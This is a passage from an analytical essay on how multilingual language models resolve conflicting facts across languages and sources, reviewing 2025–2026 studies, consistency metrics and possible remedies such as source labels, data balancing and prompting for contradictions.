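Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, built a more realistic test from Wikipedia. They gave eight models two articles on the same subject, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and asked the same question in each language. The questions were about recent facts, so the models couldn't answer them from memory.

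When only the non-English article contained the fact, the commercial models generally found it even if the question was in English. But when the researchers altered one article to contradict the other, the models mostly followed the article in the language of the question, with an average difference of 55.7 percentage points between the two languages. The table shows results from a version where the English article had the original fact and the other article had the altered one.

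| Model | English article's answer, question in the other language | English article's answer, question in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.4% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 72.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 27.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.0% | 86.3% |

Search can therefore produce separate accounts even when the model can read both articles. Poor reading skills are an unlikely explanation, because the commercial models found a fact that only one article contained.

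Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether models notice such conflicts. They hid two contradictory sentences, such as ones giving different names for a band's original singer, in collections of news articles in two languages. With collections of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave only one name in all 2,400 attempts. With about 25,000 words, it mentioned both names 13 times. The other 11 models rarely did better. The instructions asked for only a full name, which discouraged a longer answer, but models still missed most conflicts without that instruction. The models that could reason before answering ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one.

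To measure the effect of language, Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of the two sentences and recorded whether the model switched names. With English and Russian, GPT-5 mini chose the name in the English sentence both times in 93 comparisons and the name in the Russian sentence both times in four. They divide the total of 97 by 1,200 and conclude that language determined the choice in at most about 10% of cases. But 1,200 is the number of comparisons for all ten language pairs combined. Each pair has only 120, so the correct figure for English and Russian is 81%. This was the highest figure for any model and language pair in the largest collections.

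As a group, the models were biased against Russian sentences in collections of every size, although they could find the same kind of information when all the articles were in Russian. Several also favored the language of the question. Östling and Kurfalı acknowledge that a propagandist could exploit such biases by choosing which language to publish in.

The apparent source of a document matters too, but repetition can outweigh it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models tended to choose information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the weaker source reversed this preference. Newspapers print a scripted story and many sites repeat it, so it has both advantages. *The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that no model consistently relied on the right source when sources disagreed.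 Order also affected some models, with Llama models favoring earlier sources and GPT-4o often favoring the last one.

Retrieved text usually overrides what a model has memorized. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models documents that contradicted answers they had gotten right. On simple factual questions, the models kept the correct answer only 13.4% of the time on average, compared with 28.4% on questions that required more reasoning. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) includes an exception, in which a small Mistral model was given a text stating that Li Wei lives in Russia. When asked who lives there, the model answered that Li Wei does not, because the name is Chinese.

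### Consistency without accuracy

If a fire killed 40 people but a state reported 12 deaths, a model that repeats the state's figure in every language would still get a perfect score on RankC and similar measures of consistency across languages.

Chupilkin found that models leaned toward Ukraine in all 112 languages tested, but by very different amounts. If a developer removed those differences, the model's answers would depend on which language served as the standard. Matching every language to Ukrainian or to Sango would make the model equally consistent, but the answers would be very different.

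Training a model to be consistent across languages is reasonable for settled facts, such as the capital of France. On disputed facts, it could reward whichever account already appears in the most languages, which gives a government a reason to translate its version widely. A better approach would reward a model for reporting the same disagreement in every language, but a measure that compares one-word answers can't show whether it does. *ConflictScore* (2026) comes closer because it measures how answers handle conflicting evidence. However, it treats all documents equally, so a conspiracy website can create a conflict as easily as a reliable newspaper.

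### Remedies and their costs

Translating every question into English before answering would hide the gap between languages, but the model would miss facts that it can recall only in the original language. Every user would also get whatever slant English text has. If language A in the example were English, the 100 documents in language B would have little influence on anyone's answer.

Balancing the training text by language helps when a model knows too little in a small language, but it doesn't change the mix of accounts within that language. If a tenth of the Chinese pages about a politician contain official text, doubling the Chinese text doubles those pages too. To balance the accounts themselves, someone would have to sort pages by political position and decide how much weight each position deserves. Equal weight could be a mistake if one death toll comes from hundreds of independent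 witnesses and the other from a single press release.

Even perfectly balanced training data wouldn't make a model report that accounts disagree. In Krestnikov's experiment, a model trained on equal numbers of correct and consistently wrong solutions assigned the two roughly equal probabilities. Rebalancing also can't supply pages that censors deleted or that nobody dared to write.

Developers could instead label each training document with its publisher and whether a state controls that publisher. A model might then learn to attribute the official toll to the government. Li, Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the label should come at the start, because their model didn't learn to distinguish the two groups of newspapers when the names came at the end. The results also suggest a risk that labels could teach a model to trust official text more if it makes up most of the text in a language.

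Labels based on a list of websites would miss most of the official text in CulturaX, because most of it appears on other sites. They could also lead a model to discount accurate official statements, such as the announcement of Liu Xiaobo's death. Telling a model which sources to trust when it answers may not help much either. *ConflictScore* reports that when a model first rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents, its score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

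Searching in several languages gives the model accounts that it never learned or can't recall. But Ki and colleagues' results suggest that the model would still tend to follow the pages in the user's language. Translating all the pages into one language first might reduce this bias, although the team didn't test it. Even then, the model would still favor claims that are repeated on many sites.

Ki and colleagues tested whether further training could remove the preference. In Llama 3.1, it cut the difference between languages from 63 percentage points to 1.5. However, they trained the model to give the answer they had designated as correct. To use this method on a disputed massacre or election, a developer would have to decide in advance which account was true, and the model would learn to give that account without reporting the dispute.

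Telling models explicitly to look for contradictions may work better. Östling and Kurfalı cite research in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when researchers told them to look for some and let them reason first. A chatbot could do this whenever its search results disagree, though its answers would be slower and longer. This approach could also give false stories too much credit, as some chatbots did when they presented Pravda articles as one side of "conflicting reports".

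A search in Chinese also returns only the pages that censors have left online, so searching in more languages may add official accounts without the local criticism that once contradicted them. Searching doesn't change the model's weights, so the old differences would return whenever it answered from memory.
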